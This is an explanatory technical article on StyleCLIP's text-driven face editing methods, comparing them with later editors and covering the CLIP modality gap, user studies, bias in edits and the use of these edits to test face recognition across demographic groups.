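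Training a mapper took 10 to 12 hours on the same graphics card, and each edit then took 75 milliseconds. *DeltaEdit* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same figures: 99 seconds for latent optimisation, and 10 to 12 hours of training followed by 70 milliseconds per edit for the mapper. At these speeds, a mapper saves time only if someone applies one caption to at least roughly 370 to 440 photographs.

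Patashnik and colleagues also released mappers already trained for some captions, so users could apply those captions immediately. For any other phrase, a user had to train a new mapper. In daily use, this was more like using the older sliders than typing freely, although adding a new control now required only a night of computing and no labelled pictures.

### What each part of the mapper does

Patashnik and colleagues set the mapper's distance weight to 0.8 and its identity weight to 0.1 for nearly all their examples. The exception was a "Trump" edit, for which they used 2 and 0. As in latent optimisation, they dropped the identity loss for a caption that asks for another person, but with the mapper they raised the distance weight instead of lowering it.

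The StyleCLIP paper tests which parts of the design matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. It gives only a few example pictures for each change, without ratings or measurements, so the results can show that a part made a visible difference but not how often.

StyleCLIP first replaced the three networks with one and trained it on "Donald Trump", a caption that calls for changes at several levels of detail. The changes to expression and hairstyle were too weak to capture Trump's likeness, and in one example the background changed colour for no reason.

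Some captions need only two of the networks. Curly hair and a mohawk came out slightly better without the fine network. Leaving it out keeps the codes for the fine layers unchanged, which protects the picture's colours. In their gallery of hairstyles, Patashnik and colleagues used the fine network only for purple hair, where the colour has to change.

The identity loss test had a clearer result. With the distance weight at 0.8 and no identity loss, the mapper made large changes, and the face no longer looked like the same person. Doubling the distance weight to 1.6 did not solve the problem. An identity weight of 0.1, with the distance weight back at 0.8, preserved the person much better. Limiting the length of the step can't replace the identity loss, because a short step in the wrong direction may alter the features people use to recognise a face.

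Patashnik and colleagues also tested whether celebrity edits needed CLIP. They removed the CLIP term and trained a mapper to bring faces closer to a single photograph of Beyoncé, as measured by face recognition. They concluded that this could not reproduce the edit made with CLIP. One likely reason is that face recognition has to work whatever a person's hairstyle or makeup, while CLIP learned from whole pictures with captions, and those pictures also show a celebrity's usual hair and makeup.

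StyleCLIP also describes a mapper for style space that uses 16 networks instead of three. Its pictures were similar to those from the W+ mapper, so the added complexity had no apparent advantage.

With the three-network design, the edits varied from person to person. "Curly hair" and "Bob-cut hairstyle" produced hair that suited each individual and usually left other features unchanged. A caption could also name two attributes. Patashnik and colleagues trained mappers for all four combinations of straight or curly and short or long hair, and each gave the expected result.

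Patashnik and colleagues describe the mapper as more stable than latent optimisation. Lyu and colleagues call its results unstable and entangled, based on sample pictures in a comparison with their own editor. Both descriptions can be true, since the mapper can be more stable than latent optimisation and still change things that the caption doesn't mention. Patashnik and colleagues themselves found that the mapper sometimes fell short when an edit had to change one fine detail and nothing else.

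### How much the steps differ between faces

A mapper can produce a different step for every face. To measure how much the steps vary in practice, Patashnik and colleagues converted the portraits in the CelebA-HQ test set into codes and fed the codes to mappers for eight captions. For each caption, they calculated the cosine similarity between the steps for every pair of faces.

| Caption | Mean cosine similarity between steps |
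| --- | --- |
| Afro | 0.84 |
| Curly | 0.84 |
| Beyonce | 0.83 |
| Mohawk | 0.82 |
| Bob-cut | 0.82 |
| Surprised | 0.79 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.77 |
| Purple hair | 0.73 |

These values are high, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0. For seven of the captions, the standard deviation was between 0.08 and 0.15. The paper gives 0.893 for "Surprised", but numbers between −1 and 1 that average 0.79 can't have a standard deviation that large, so it is probably a misprint for 0.0893.

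But the steps were not identical. A cosine similarity of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of 33 degrees, and 0.73 to 43 degrees. Abdal and colleagues gave each face its own path in StyleFlow because they had found angles of up to 36 degrees. Patashnik and colleagues found angles of about the same size but concluded that one direction could work for every face.

A single shared direction would lie closer to a typical step for a caption than two typical steps lie to each other. If we scale the steps for one caption to length 1 and average them over many faces, the average has a length of about √c, where c is the mean similarity between pairs of steps. The mean similarity between the individual steps and this average is also about √c, which is 0.85 to 0.92 for the eight captions.

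Some of the agreement may come from the mapper rather than from StyleGAN's latent space. One small network produces every step for a caption, and its training favours short steps that work on many faces, so similar steps are an easy solution. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the steps and cannot show whether the remaining differences made the curls suit each person. But if one direction per phrase gave good enough pictures, nobody would need to train a mapper for each new caption. Patashnik and colleagues built their third technique on that possibility.

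## How does StyleCLIP turn a phrase into an edit for any face?

StyleCLIP's third technique, called global directions, computes one edit direction for a phrase and applies it to every photograph. Patashnik and colleagues chose style space (S) for it, because precise edits were hard to make in W+ without side effects. If s is a photograph's list of channel settings, the edited picture is

G(s + αΔs)

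where Δs is the edit direction and α is its strength. Δs has one number for each channel, and most of these numbers are usually zero. The difficulty is to work out which channels a phrase such as "grey hair" should change, and by how much, without any example pictures of grey hair.

StyleCLIP turns a phrase into an edit by comparing directions in CLIP's embedding space. Changing the words from "hair" to "grey hair" shifts the text embedding, and changing one channel setting shifts a picture's embedding. If the two shifts are in similar directions, the channel probably affects how grey the hair is.

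### Subtracting one phrase from another

The user types a target phrase, such as "a sports car", and a neutral phrase, such as "a car", which describes the same subject without the desired attribute. StyleCLIP subtracts the neutral phrase's embedding from the target's, which removes most of what the phrases share and leaves what distinguishes a sports car from other cars.

The neutral phrase affects the result as much as the target does. Lyu and colleagues tested this with DeltaEdit, their own editor, which also subtracts one text embedding from another. When both phrases mentioned bangs and only the target mentioned black hair, the edit changed only the hair colour. With "face is sad" as the neutral phrase and "face with bangs" as the target, the edit added bangs but also made the face happier, because the subtraction moves a picture away from whatever the neutral phrase describes. "Face"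 worked well as the neutral phrase for portraits, but edits failed with "a" or "church". *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) lists the need for a neutral phrase as a limitation of StyleCLIP, because the user has to supply it as well as the instruction.

A single pair of phrases would give an unreliable direction, because CLIP is sensitive to differences in wording that hardly matter to people. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a dog that CLIP classified correctly when the choices were "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog". When both captions began with "photograph of the" instead, CLIP labelled it a frog. Such changes in wording can reduce these models' accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

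To reduce this problem, StyleCLIP inserts each phrase into 80 sentence templates, including "a bad photo of a {}", "a cropped photo of the {}" and "a painting of a {}". OpenAI had already used these templates to classify pictures with CLIP, and averaging over them raised accuracy by 3.5 per cent compared with a single sentence. StyleCLIP averages the 80 embeddings for each phrase, subtracts the neutral phrase's average from the target phrase's, and scales the result to length 1 to get the text direction, Δt. Both phrases go into the same templates, so anything that "a bad photo" adds to both averages largely cancels out.

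### Measuring what each channel does

StyleCLIP also uses CLIP to measure how each channel changes a picture. It makes two pictures from the same code, one with the channel's setting raised by five standard deviations and one with it lowered by the same amount, and keeps all other settings the same. CLIP converts both pictures into embeddings, and the difference between the embeddings gives the direction in which the channel moves that picture. Patashnik and colleagues repeated this with 100 pairs of pictures for each channel and averaged the differences. A channel may affect a bald man and a long-haired woman differently, and averaging brings out the effect that the pairs have in common.

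Let Δi_c stand for the difference within one pair for channel c, and Δi for the change that the finished edit should make to a picture's embedding. The relevance of the channel is

R_c = average over the pairs of (Δi_c · Δi)

StyleCLIP uses the text direction Δt in place of Δi, which is unknown because the edited picture does not exist yet. A large positive R_c means raising the channel's setting moves pictures towards the target phrase, and a large negative value means lowering it does. A value near zero means the channel has little to do with the phrase.

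StyleCLIP is fast because it averages the 100 differences before multiplying by Δt. This gives the same result as multiplying each difference by Δt and then averaging, but it lets StyleCLIP store one average difference per channel before anyone types a phrase. The stored table holds about 3.1 million numbers, 512 for each of the 6,048 channels that build up a picture. Any later phrase can use the same table. For example, *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) applies it to the difference between "a face with Eyeglasses" and "a face".

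### Choosing the channels and the strength

Almost every channel will have a relevance slightly above or below zero, and changing thousands of settings at once would alter much more than the hair. StyleCLIP therefore ignores channels whose relevance is too small. With a threshold β, the edit direction for channel c is

Δs_c = R_c if |R_c| ≥ β
Δs_c = 0 otherwise

Channels that pass the threshold keep their scores, so the most relevant ones change the most. The rule compares the absolute value |R_c| with β, so a channel with a strongly negative score also stays in the edit.

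The table shows how this could work for "grey hair". The channels and scores are invented, and a real generator has thousands of channels. The last two columns give the change in each setting, α times Δs_c, for α = 3.

| What the channel controls | Relevance R_c | Change with β = 0.20 | Change with β = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greyness of the hair | 0.30 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Depth of wrinkles | 0.14 | 0 | +0.42 |
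| Fullness of the face | −0.11 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Brightness of the background | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With the high threshold, only the hair channel passes, so the rest of the face doesn't change. With the low threshold, the edit also deepens the wrinkles and makes the face thinner. The background channel falls below both thresholds.

Raising α to 6 would double every change in the table without adding any channels. With the low threshold, it would also double the wrinkles, so a user who wants much greyer hair on a young face has to raise β as well. Setting α to −3 would reverse every change and make the hair darker.

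Patashnik and colleagues found this pattern when they edited a real generator's pictures with "grey hair". A high β changed only the hair colour, while a lower β also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face. Negative values of α made the hair darker. β had a similar effect with the phrase "a photo of a male face". A high value changed only the facial features, and a lower one also changed hair length and added or removed facial hair.

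The extra changes are sometimes wanted. Someone who asks for an older face probably wants grey hair, wrinkles and a different skin colour together, and a high β might leave out some of them. Using too few channels can also cause unrelated changes. In *StyleMC*, Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues (2021) could make hair blonde by changing a single channel, but when they tried to create a mohawk the same way, the edit made other changes such as adding eyeglasses. StyleCLIP cannot determine which side effects the user wants, so the user chooses β.

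### Do texts and pictures change in the same direction?

Using Δt in place of Δi assumes that the same change of meaning moves text and image embeddings in the same direction. Patashnik and colleagues reason that CLIP's training scales every embedding to length 1, so only its direction carries meaning. In areas of the space that training has covered well, they expect the text and image shifts for the same change to point in roughly the same direction. They expect individual texts and pictures to match less closely, because a picture has more attributes than a sentence can describe and one sentence fits many pictures.

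This reasoning explains why StyleCLIP can ignore length, but not why the differences should be parallel. They would be parallel if every picture had the same embedding as its caption, but the two are far apart. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured an average distance of 1.18 between the embeddings of everyday photographs and their captions. Two unrelated embeddings, at right angles to each other, would be 1.41 apart. CLIP's training also doesn't compare texts with other texts or pictures with other pictures. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that even when two texts are equally close to a picture, training doesn't limit how similar they are to each other.

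CLIP's image embeddings lie in one region of the space and its text embeddings in another, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Its size doesn't depend much on how many numbers each embedding contains. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the gap varied by only about 5 per cent across four models trained from scratch with embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers.

A gap does not have to be a problem for StyleCLIP. Suppose that every picture's embedding equals its caption's embedding plus the same vector g. For two pictures i₀ and i₁ with captions t₀ and t₁,

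i₁ − i₀ = (t₁ + g) − (t₀ + g) = t₁ − t₀

The gap cancels out and the assumption holds exactly.

Chowers and colleagues prove that contrastive training can lead to this result. Before training, the embeddings form two small clusters, one for pictures and one for texts, that are far apart. Training first flattens each cluster along the line that joins them. If every picture and every text then gets an equal share of the matches, the forces along this line cancel out, and training aligns pictures with their captions in all the other directions. Training can stop with the gap still large because a picture only has to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions. The proof depends on the matches being equally shared, which was approximately true late in a small simulation but not at the start.

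In real models the gap is only roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues compared the gap for each picture-caption pair with the average gap and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.70. When they first averaged the pictures and captions for each class of object, the similarity rose to 0.94. StyleCLIP averages over different things, templates and pictures, but this may help in a similar way.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They found that a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the average picture and the average text. But texts also differed from one another along this direction. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted a fixed amount of it from every picture's embedding, 27 per cent of the models' classifications changed. None would have changed if all the texts had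 been equally far along the direction, because every class's score would have fallen by the same amount. Subtracting "hair" from "grey hair" may therefore not remove all of the gap between pictures and texts.

Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025) tested the assumption most directly in *AIR*, which lists StyleCLIP among the methods that depend on it. They took pairs of classes from six image datasets and averaged the image embeddings for each class. They then compared the difference between the two averages with the difference between the embeddings of the class names. In all eight models they tested, including several versions of CLIP, the directions of these two differences tended to agree less when the classes were further apart.

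In one example using the Bernese mountain dog, the cosine similarity between the text direction and the image direction was 0.72 when the starting point was a Scottish terrier and 0.42 when it was a grey wolf. The corresponding angles are about 44 and 65 degrees. Unrelated directions would have a similarity close to 0, so the text gives useful information in both cases, but the two directions are not "nearly identical" in either.

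Liu and colleagues found a lower similarity in a test closer to face editing. They examined StyleGAN-NADA, which uses a CLIP text direction to retrain a whole generator. For changing adults into babies, the similarity between its text direction and the direction found from real pictures was only 0.32. This is a much bigger change than adding grey hair or a smile. If the link with distance also holds for faces, the two directions should match more closely for small edits, but the six collections contain classes of objects, not versions of the same face.

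Some practical evidence suggests that using differences between embeddings works for faces. Lyu and colleagues trained two editors on pictures alone and then gave them text. The version that used the embeddings themselves turned every face into much the same average face with the requested attribute. DeltaEdit, which used differences between embeddings, made the requested changes and kept the individual faces. When the researchers plotted embeddings of faces and captions in two dimensions, pictures and texts formed separate groups, but the differences between pictures lay close to the differences between texts. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaSpace*, found the same pattern for everyday scenes. Such plots can distort distances, so the editing results are stronger evidence. Those results show that differences match across pictures and text better than the embeddings themselves do,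 but not how closely they match.

StyleCLIP can work with a fairly poor match because it uses Δt only to score channels. With a similarity of 0.42, Δt is the sum of a part of length 0.42 that points in the right direction and a part of length 0.91 at right angles to it. If no channel moves pictures in the direction of the second part, all the scores shrink in proportion and the right channels still score highest. The user can make up for the lower scores with a lower β and a higher α. If some channel does move pictures in that direction, the second part distorts its score, and the edit may change something unrelated to the phrase.

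Patashnik and colleagues also had trouble with large changes. Their method turned tigers into lions but sometimes failed to turn them into wolves. The results on distance would suggest such failures, but they point to another cause, the greater change of shape that a wolf requires. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Four hours of preparation and 72 milliseconds per edit

Patashnik and colleagues took about four hours to build the table of channel effects on the same consumer graphics card they used to time their other techniques. If the table covers 6,048 channels, with 100 pairs of pictures for each, StyleGAN2 has to generate about 1.2 million pictures. The table has to be built only once for each generator, but a car generator needs its own because its channels control different things from a face generator's.

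After that, an edit with any phrase took 72 milliseconds. For a new phrase, CLIP's text encoder processes 160 short sentences, and the program multiplies the resulting direction by the stored table. StyleGAN2 then generates one picture. This method doesn't require repeating a search, as latent optimisation does, or training a network, as the mapper does.

At 72 milliseconds per picture, a computer can draw almost 14 a second, fast enough for a user to move a slider and watch the face change. The α slider only multiplies the same direction by a different number, and the β slider only changes which stored scores count, so CLIP doesn't have to process the phrase again. InterFaceGAN offered similar sliders for age or glasses, but with StyleCLIP the user can create a new one by typing.

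In a video demonstration by Patashnik and colleagues, the program chose starting values according to the type of image. For real faces, it set β so that 20 channels were active, about one in 300, and set the strength, α, to 3. For cars and generated cats, it used 100 channels, with a strength of 3 for cars and 7 for cats. The user could then adjust both values. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this adjustment took 8 or 9 seconds per edit.

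StyleMC also finds a direction that works for every face, but without StyleCLIP's long preparation. It starts with a direction of zeros and adjusts it for each phrase, using 128 generated pictures, a CLIP score and an identity loss. Kocasarı and colleagues report that this takes 5 seconds and needs no neutral phrase. StyleCLIP's four hours of preparation would be enough for 2,880 such searches, although the two teams used different graphics cards. StyleMC needs far less computing for somebody with only a few phrases in mind, while StyleCLIP suits people who want to try one phrase after another, because it does nearly all its computing before they start.

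Global directions are fast partly because the method never uses CLIP or ArcFace to score the edited photograph. Users therefore have to judge for themselves whether the hair is grey enough and whether the face still belongs to the same person.

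## How well did StyleCLIP work, and what did its successors fix?

Patashnik and colleagues evaluated StyleCLIP mostly by eye, printing example pictures side by side with those from five other editors. They ran no user study. Better evidence came later, from teams that tested StyleCLIP against their own editors.

### The comparisons in the StyleCLIP paper

The first comparison used three captions that require different amounts of change to the face. "Trump" requires blonde hair, squinting eyes, an open mouth, a somewhat swollen face and Trump's likeness, while "without wrinkles" affects only the skin.

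| Caption | Latent mapper | Global direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Trump" | Came closer to his likeness | Added the general features but not his identity |
| "Mohawk" | Satisfactory | Satisfactory, but slightly weaker |
| "Without wrinkles" | Failed | Removed the wrinkles and changed little else |

TediGAN failed with all three captions. Its developers had recently updated the software to use CLIP, so the version tested differed somewhat from the one in their paper.

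Patashnik and colleagues attribute the mapper's failure with wrinkles to W+, where attributes are more entangled than in style space. They saw the same pattern with "Obama", "Angry" and "beard". They recommend the mapper for complex edits, especially those that change identity, and global directions for simple ones. Kocasarı and colleagues, who developed StyleMC, later ran two of these captions. Their result for "Trump" agreed, but their global direction hardly changed the picture for "Mohawk", perhaps because the two teams chose different edit strengths.

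The second test compared global directions with GANSpace, InterFaceGAN and the single-channel edits of Wu and colleagues. It covered only gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes that all four methods could change. For fairness, Patashnik and colleagues adjusted the edits so that each changed a classifier's score for the attribute by the same amount. GANSpace also changed skin colour and lighting, and InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes made the face look like a different person. Global directions gave almost the same pictures as single channels, which changed only the requested attribute. The similarity is not surprising, since both methods adjust the same style-space settings, but StyleCLIP needed no example pictures.

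Matching the strengths made the comparison fairer, but the team still chose which portraits to print, and a few portraits can't show how often an edit fails.

### What people preferred

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP2GAN*, asked 20 people to compare edits from four programs. For accuracy, participants considered whether the edit matched the text and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of votes each program received.

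| Editor | Accuracy, celebrity portraits | Realism, celebrity portraits | Accuracy, other photographs | Realism, other photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ManiGAN | 10.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| TediGAN | 16.0 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| StyleCLIP | 28.5 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 21.5 |
| CLIP2GAN | 45.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 46.5 |

StyleCLIP was clearly more accurate than the two older editors, but no more realistic than TediGAN overall. CLIP2GAN had the best score in every column. It uses a network that learns to turn a picture's CLIP embedding into a latent code that reproduces the picture. The network can also convert a phrase's embedding into a code, which the program adds to the photograph's code. An embedding of 512 numbers leaves out much of the hair, skin texture and background, so Wang and colleagues trained the network against a discriminator to fill in these details. This should make the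 hair look real, but it may not match the person's own.

Lyu and colleagues tested DeltaEdit against StyleCLIP's global directions with 40 people. They ran StyleCLIP at strengths of 2, 3 and 4 and asked which of the four resulting pictures was the most accurate edit. DeltaEdit got 62.25 per cent of the choices, and the three StyleCLIP versions got 19, 9 and 9.75 per cent. The answers about realism are easier to interpret, because StyleCLIP's votes for accuracy were divided among three versions, whereas participants could mark as many pictures as they liked as realistic. Participants called DeltaEdit's pictures realistic 90.25 per cent of the time. For StyleCLIP the figure fell from 50 per cent at the lowest strength to 28.75 per cent at the highest. The test fixed StyleCLIP's settings, and a user who adjusted each edit would probably have got better pictures.

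Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report the most one-sided result in *One Model to Edit Them All*, which introduces their own editor, FFCLIP. They asked 35 people to choose the best edit for each of six captions, giving equal weight to the match with the text, the person's identity and realism. FFCLIP got 191 of the 210 votes, StyleCLIP 11 and TediGAN 8. Software measurements on 1,000 portraits also put FFCLIP ahead. With the caption "Bald", StyleCLIP's pictures had about 3.6 times as much hair left as FFCLIP's. With "Aged 10", an age classifier's estimates missed the target by an average of 17 years for StyleCLIP's faces and 10 years for FFCLIP's.

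In *HairCLIP*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) had 20 people rank three editors on hair edits from 1 (best) to 3, which shows how close the runner-up was better than votes for a single winner would. For realism, their own editor averaged 1.42, StyleCLIP's mapper 1.63 and TediGAN 2.95. The mapper was therefore a close second on hair edits, which it had handled well in the original StyleCLIP paper.

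In all four studies, the team that ran the test had also built the winning method. The teams all found that StyleCLIP could be improved, which is convincing, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the captions, the settings and how people voted.

### Adjusting every edit by hand

Global directions need a neutral phrase, a target phrase, a strength (α) and a threshold (β). In April 2021, an early user tried the software on a portrait of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and published the settings for each edit. Some of them were:

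| Neutral phrase | Target phrase | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| face | tanned face | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| face with hair | face with Hi-top fade hair | 8.6 | 0.17 |
| face with nose | face with flared nostrils | 6.3 | 0.09 |
| face | Elon Musk face | 4.3 | 0.12 |
| face | robot face | 10 | 0.08 |

Both numbers vary by a factor of more than two, and a user can't tell from the phrases which values to choose. The wording also took some trial and error. "Serious face" produced a pout, and the user got a more serious expression by asking for "laughing face" with a strength of −6.3.

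Zuckerberg's nostrils were barely visible in the portrait, and the request for flared nostrils changed the structure of his whole face until they showed. This may be because StyleCLIP's stored table holds averages over many faces, so the program can't account for features hidden in a particular photograph. With a low threshold, the edit can easily include channels that reshape the face if they tend to make nostrils more visible.

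Lyu and colleagues found the same problem with strength. When they kept the threshold at 0.03, "big eyes" looked best with α at 1 and "black clothes" with α at 4. The prompt "blue suit" also produced blue eyes, earrings and a slightly open mouth.

DeltaEdit avoids the search for a strength by learning how far to move. Its training data are pairs of pictures without any text, drawn from 58,000 photographs and 200,000 generated faces. For each pair, the program computes the difference between the two CLIP embeddings, Δi, and the difference between the two lists of channel settings, Δs. A network receives Δi, together with the first picture's embedding and settings, and predicts a step Δs′. Training reduces

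‖Δs′ − Δs‖ + 1 − cos(Δs′, Δs)

The cosine term depends only on the direction of the step, but the first term also penalises a step of the wrong length. To edit a photograph, the user supplies two phrases, and the difference between their embeddings replaces Δi. Training took 2.7 hours and each edit took 73 milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues kept StyleCLIP's four-hour table of channel effects, which they use to leave out irrelevant channels, so their method still has a threshold, which they set once for the whole comparison.

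StyleMC replaces StyleCLIP's long preparation with a 5-second search for each phrase. Kocasarı and colleagues made the search this fast partly by generating small pictures. Using the generator's layers only up to 256×256 pixels gave edits comparable to those from the full 1024×1024, which took 18 seconds. At 128×128, the search took 3 seconds but didn't find suitable directions. Searching with 32 pictures took 1.2 seconds but gave slightly unnatural edits, while using 1,024 took 35 seconds and wasn't clearly better than using 128. The user still has to adjust the weight of the identity loss, which ranged from 0.1 to 6 depending on the edit.

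### One network for many phrases

StyleCLIP needed a new mapper for each caption because the mapper received only the photograph's latent code. A single mapper can be trained on many captions instead, but it must also receive the caption as an input.

HairCLIP supplies the caption's CLIP embedding, e, inside every block of the network. If x stands for the numbers that a layer has just produced, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the block changes them to

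x′ = (1 + f(e)) × (x − μ)/σ + g(e)

where f and g are small networks. This is the same combination of multiplying and adding that ManiGAN used to combine text with a picture. One set of trained weights can then produce a different step for each description. Wei and colleagues trained HairCLIP on 44 hairstyles and 12 hair colours. They send the hairstyle to the networks for the coarse and medium layers and the colour to the network for the fine layers, so a user can change either one alone. CLIP also embeds pictures, so a photograph of the desired hair can replace the description. HairCLIP gave plausible results for some descriptions that it had never met in training, including "mushroom hairstyle" and "silver hair".

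HairCLIP also preserved more of the original picture than StyleCLIP. Its edits scored 0.83 for facial similarity, measured with a face recognition network, against StyleCLIP's 0.79. Outside the hair, its pixel similarity to the original was 27.8 decibels against 23.2, or roughly a third of the squared error. Much of this advantage probably comes from an extra penalty for changing anything outside the hair, which StyleCLIP's mapper did not have. When Wei and colleagues removed the penalty in a separate test, the pixel score fell from 27.0 to 19.9. Removing the identity loss reduced facial similarity from 0.85 to 0.25.

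Deciding in advance which layers control which attribute works for hair, but a general editor must also handle expressions and ages. FFCLIP's network determines the relevant layers for each edit. It uses a technique called cross-attention to compare the caption's embedding with each of the 18 lists of numbers in the photograph's W+ code and compute a weight for each list. It then multiplies the lists by these weights and adds a correction of 512 numbers, because one attribute can depend on several layers at once. The network repeats these steps in four successive blocks to refine the edit.

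To test whether this machinery was necessary, Zhu and colleagues also trained a StyleCLIP-style mapper on all their captions together. The resulting pictures did not reflect the text. With the caption "Angry", a classifier's score for anger was 0.07, compared with 0.58 for FFCLIP.

FFCLIP learned from 44 phrases about faces. It can combine familiar ideas in new ways, as in "Beard blond mohawk hair", but Zhu and colleagues say it can't change hair colour unless some training phrases concern hair. In that respect, a single network can be less flexible than StyleCLIP, which allowed any phrase if the user accepted the wait or the adjustments. DeltaEdit comes closer to combining the convenience of a single network with the freedom to use any phrase, because its training uses no phrases. Lyu and colleagues later connected it to a diffusion model as well as to StyleGAN.

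### Beyond what the generator can draw

All these editors can only produce pictures that their generator can draw. When the early user asked for Goku, a character from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, the edit gave Zuckerberg larger, darker hair and paler skin but left him with a human face. Wei and colleagues report the same limit for rare hairstyles, and Kocasarı and colleagues could not add beards to pictures of children.

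StyleCLIP failed to turn tigers into wolves because it was hard to reach a wolf from a particular tiger by moving in a single direction. The generator itself could presumably produce a wolf, since it had learned from photographs of wolves as well as tigers, lions and foxes.

*StyleGAN-NADA* (2021), which Patashnik co-wrote, removes the restriction by changing the generator itself. It makes two copies of a trained generator and trains only one of them. Both copies generate a picture from the same latent code, and CLIP embeds the two pictures. Training aligns the difference between the two embeddings with the difference between the embeddings of two phrases, such as "photo" and "sketch". The method needs no example pictures of the new kind.

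Comparing differences was essential, because training that only raised the similarity between each picture and the target phrase failed for every kind of picture and every change in the test. Training that compared differences could alter both style and shape far beyond what the original generator could draw, but only towards things CLIP had learned about. Retraining affects every picture the generator makes, so each new target requires a new generator. An edit direction is better for a small change such as a different haircut.

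### Details lost before the edit

HairCLIP, FFCLIP, DeltaEdit and StyleMC share another weakness with StyleCLIP because they use the same encoder, e4e, which makes editing easier but loses some likeness. Comparisons between editors can hide this loss. In Wei and colleagues' examples, the "before" picture is already StyleGAN2's reconstruction, so an edit can preserve the face in that picture even if it doesn't quite look like the person in the photograph.

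*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) avoids the tradeoff between likeness and ease of editing by keeping the code and adjusting the generator. The first step finds a code that gives a similar but imperfect picture. This code, called the pivot, then stays fixed while training changes the generator's weights to reduce

L_LPIPS(x, xᵖ) + λ L_L2(x, xᵖ)

where x is the photograph and xᵖ is the picture that the generator currently draws from the pivot. The first term measures visible difference with a neural network and the second compares pixels. The face moves closer to the photograph, and the code remains in a part of latent space where edits work well. The generator has to start from the photograph's own code, because training did not succeed from a random or an average one.

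After tuning, a user can apply edit directions from other methods, such as InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. Each new photograph requires a round of training, although one tuned generator can reproduce several people, as in a demonstration with a group of political and business leaders.

### Bias in the edits

The early user also tested the stereotype that soldiers are men and teachers are women. Changing "face" to "soldier face" made Zuckerberg look more masculine, and changing it to "teacher face" made him look more feminine. The test used one portrait and different settings for each phrase, so it shows only that such an edit is possible, not how common it is.

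Subtracting "face" from "soldier face" leaves everything that CLIP associates with soldiers. If the training captions that mention soldiers mostly accompanied pictures of men, the difference includes maleness, and StyleCLIP gives high relevance to channels that make a face more masculine. Raising β helps only if those channels score lower than the ones for the intended change. A neutral phrase that already states the person's sex might cancel some of the effect.

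The generator also adds its own correlations. Kocasarı and colleagues found that adding makeup tended to make people look younger, so they increased the weight of the identity loss to prevent this. Zhu and colleagues warn that their edits can drastically change a person's skin colour. They attribute this to biases in CLIP but do not measure how often it happens.

### Using StyleCLIP to test face recognition

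A tool that changes one attribute of a face is also useful for finding out what confuses face recognition. In *Counterface*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures in which the second shows the same face with one change, such as sunglasses or a beard. The pairs cover 20 attributes across eight groups of people, defined by sex and four ethnicities. Such pairs would be very hard to collect as real photographs, because lighting and pose would change too.

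They generated 900 faces for each group with a diffusion model and edited them with either StyleCLIP or SEGA, a diffusion-based editor. After trying both on every attribute, they chose StyleCLIP for four, SEGA for seven and either one for the other nine. For StyleCLIP, they used the generator's reconstruction as the "before" picture so that inversion errors would not count as part of the edit. Finding good settings took 5 to 10 minutes per attribute.

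This gave them 144,000 candidate pairs, which they checked with software until they had 75 good pairs for each attribute and group, or ran out of candidates. A pair had to be free of visible artifacts, show the requested change and show no unrelated change. Of the 26,733 pairs that met the first two conditions, only 11,821 met the third. More than half of the apparently successful edits were rejected for changing something else, although some rejections may be mistakes by the AI models that compared the attributes.

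Ramesh and colleagues checked 1,583 pairs of pictures and found distortions that the software had missed in 27 of them, or 1.7 per cent. That figure combines both editors and counts only what the software overlooked, so it doesn't measure how often StyleCLIP produces distortions. In a survey of the same pairs, most respondents thought that both pictures showed the same person for 95 per cent of them. But the majority confirmed the software's judgement of the attributes for only 63 per cent of the pairs it had accepted.

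The share of candidates that passed also varied between groups, sometimes for no obvious reason. For headbands it was 93 per cent for Indian women, 89 per cent for white men and 5 per cent for Indian men. For face masks it was 100 per cent for Indian women and 6 per cent for Indian men. Either the editors or the checking software must work much worse for some groups, but it is impossible to tell which from the pass rates.

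Ramesh and colleagues then ran the accepted pairs through six face recognition systems. They set each system's threshold so that it would wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which Amazon's Rekognition, one of the two most reliable systems, failed to recognise the same person after the edit.

| Group | Sunglasses | Face mask | Thick beard | Heavy makeup |
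| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asian men | 24.0 | 13.3 | 24.0 | 0 |
| East Asian women | 29.3 | 18.7 | 55.8 | 0 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 0 |
| White men | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| White women | 2.7 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Indian men | 2.7 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Indian women | 2.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 | 0 |

With 75 pairs in most cells, 2.7 per cent is only two failures, so the small differences mean little, though the large ones are harder to dismiss. Rekognition had few problems with sunglasses except on East Asian faces, and a beard was far more likely to prevent a match for East Asian men than for other men. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that bearded East Asian men are rarer in the training photographs. FaceNet, an older system, failed with sunglasses in 19 to 76 per cent of pairs, depending on the group.

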